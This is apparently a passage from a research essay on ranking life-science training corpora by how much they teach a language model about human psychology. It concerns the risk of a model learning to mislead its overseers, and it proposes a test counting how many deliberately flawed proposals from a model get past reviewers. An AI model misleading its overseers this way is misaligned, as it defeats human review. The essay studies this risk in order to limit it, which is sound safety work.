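Infectious-disease epidemiology studies how infections spread, which depends partly on how people behave. Classifying it under infectious disease rather than public health can greatly change where infectious disease ranks. Suppose an infectious-disease corpus contains 80 million words about pathogens, which provide 0.5 units, and 20 million words of epidemiology, which provide 4 units. The whole corpus has 4.5 units per 100 million words, but only about 0.6 without the epidemiology. If immunology has 1.5, infectious disease ranks above it when epidemiology is included and below it when epidemiology is excluded.

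The obvious remedy is to score pathogen biology and epidemiology separately, dividing the papers by a criterion independent of the measure being tested. If the classifier that flags psychological text also decided which papers counted as epidemiology, epidemiology would score highly because of how it was defined. A better criterion would be the type of data a paper reports, such as laboratory cultures or counts of human cases.

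Gut microbiology is harder to divide. A researcher could put studies of mood in their own field, but the remaining papers would still have introductions about mood, and some may include volunteers' reports of their diet and symptoms. Training one extra model on these papers without their introductions would show how much the model learns about psychology from the introductions. If the gain barely changed, the developer could leave them in. If most of it disappeared, cutting the introductions would lose less data than excluding the field. The volunteers' reports would need the same check, because they record what people said about themselves.

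### From a ranking to a threshold

A developer deciding which life-science fields to include cannot get a cutoff from a ranking, because a ranking shows only how the fields compare with one another. The top field could reveal a trivial amount about people, or the bottom field a dangerous amount.

Publishing the gains along with the ranks helps, especially if the researcher converts them into an equivalent amount of psychology text. But no experiment appears to have shown how large a gain lets a system mislead its overseers. Any limit on the gain would have to come from a test of that ability. For example, reviewers could judge engineering proposals, some deliberately flawed, from models trained on different corpora, and the developer could record how many flawed proposals passed. A model trained only on physics and mathematics would provide the baseline.

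The ranking would then give the order in which to add fields. The developer would start with the least psychological field and add the others in turn, training a model on the combined corpus and running the test each time, until the pass rate for flawed proposals rose noticeably above the baseline. The combined model needs testing because its gain may differ from the sum of the fields' separate gains. The developer must also weigh each field's usefulness. Immunology might reveal twice as much about people as plant genetics and still deserve a place if the system's purpose is to find new treatments.

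### Gaming the measure

Once a dataset's score determines whether a developer may use it, suppliers have a reason to lower that score. They could delete the sentences that a known classifier flags and leave the drug-trial tables, from which a model might learn when patients give up. Deleting flagged text can be legitimate, since the filters that Rathi and Radford used removed real medical knowledge.

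Comparing independent methods would help tell the two cases apart. If trimming cut a corpus's flagged share from 3 to 0.5 per cent but its psychology gain only from 0.020 to 0.018 bits, it would have removed the vocabulary and left most of the information. An outside body could also keep some test items secret and replace them regularly.

Training-based measures also have weaknesses. Every field's gain would look reassuringly small if a developer chose a base corpus so rich in human text that each field added almost nothing, or a model too small to register a difference. To prevent this, the outside body should set the base corpus and model size, and the developer should report each model's total surprise on the human responses as well as the gain. Nobody appears to have tested how well these precautions would work for psychology.

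### Expert judgement

A panel of scientists might produce much the same ranking for a tiny fraction of the cost. The panel would probably match the top and bottom of the ranking, since most people could place psychiatry above enzyme chemistry without a training run. There seems to be no evidence on whether it would match the middle, but this would be easy to test. The 24 fields form 276 pairs, and an expert who spent a minute on each would finish in under five hours.

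The researcher would compute tau between the experts' combined ranking and the one from training, and also between two training rankings from separate runs. If both were about 0.8, the experts' ranking would agree with the training ranking about as closely as the two training rankings agreed with each other, and there would be little reason to repeat the training for similar fields. If the experts agreed with one another but not with the training results, they might only share the same preconceptions about how the fields rank.

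Experts are likely to do worse where the information is not visible in the text, or where the answer depends on what else the model has read. They also cannot say how many bits a field is worth. It would therefore make sense to rank the fields with experts and subject headings first, and train models only on those whose order is still in doubt. If six fields remained, three runs for each and three for a neutral comparison would take at most about 46,000 hours at a billion parameters, less than a quarter of what the full study would take.
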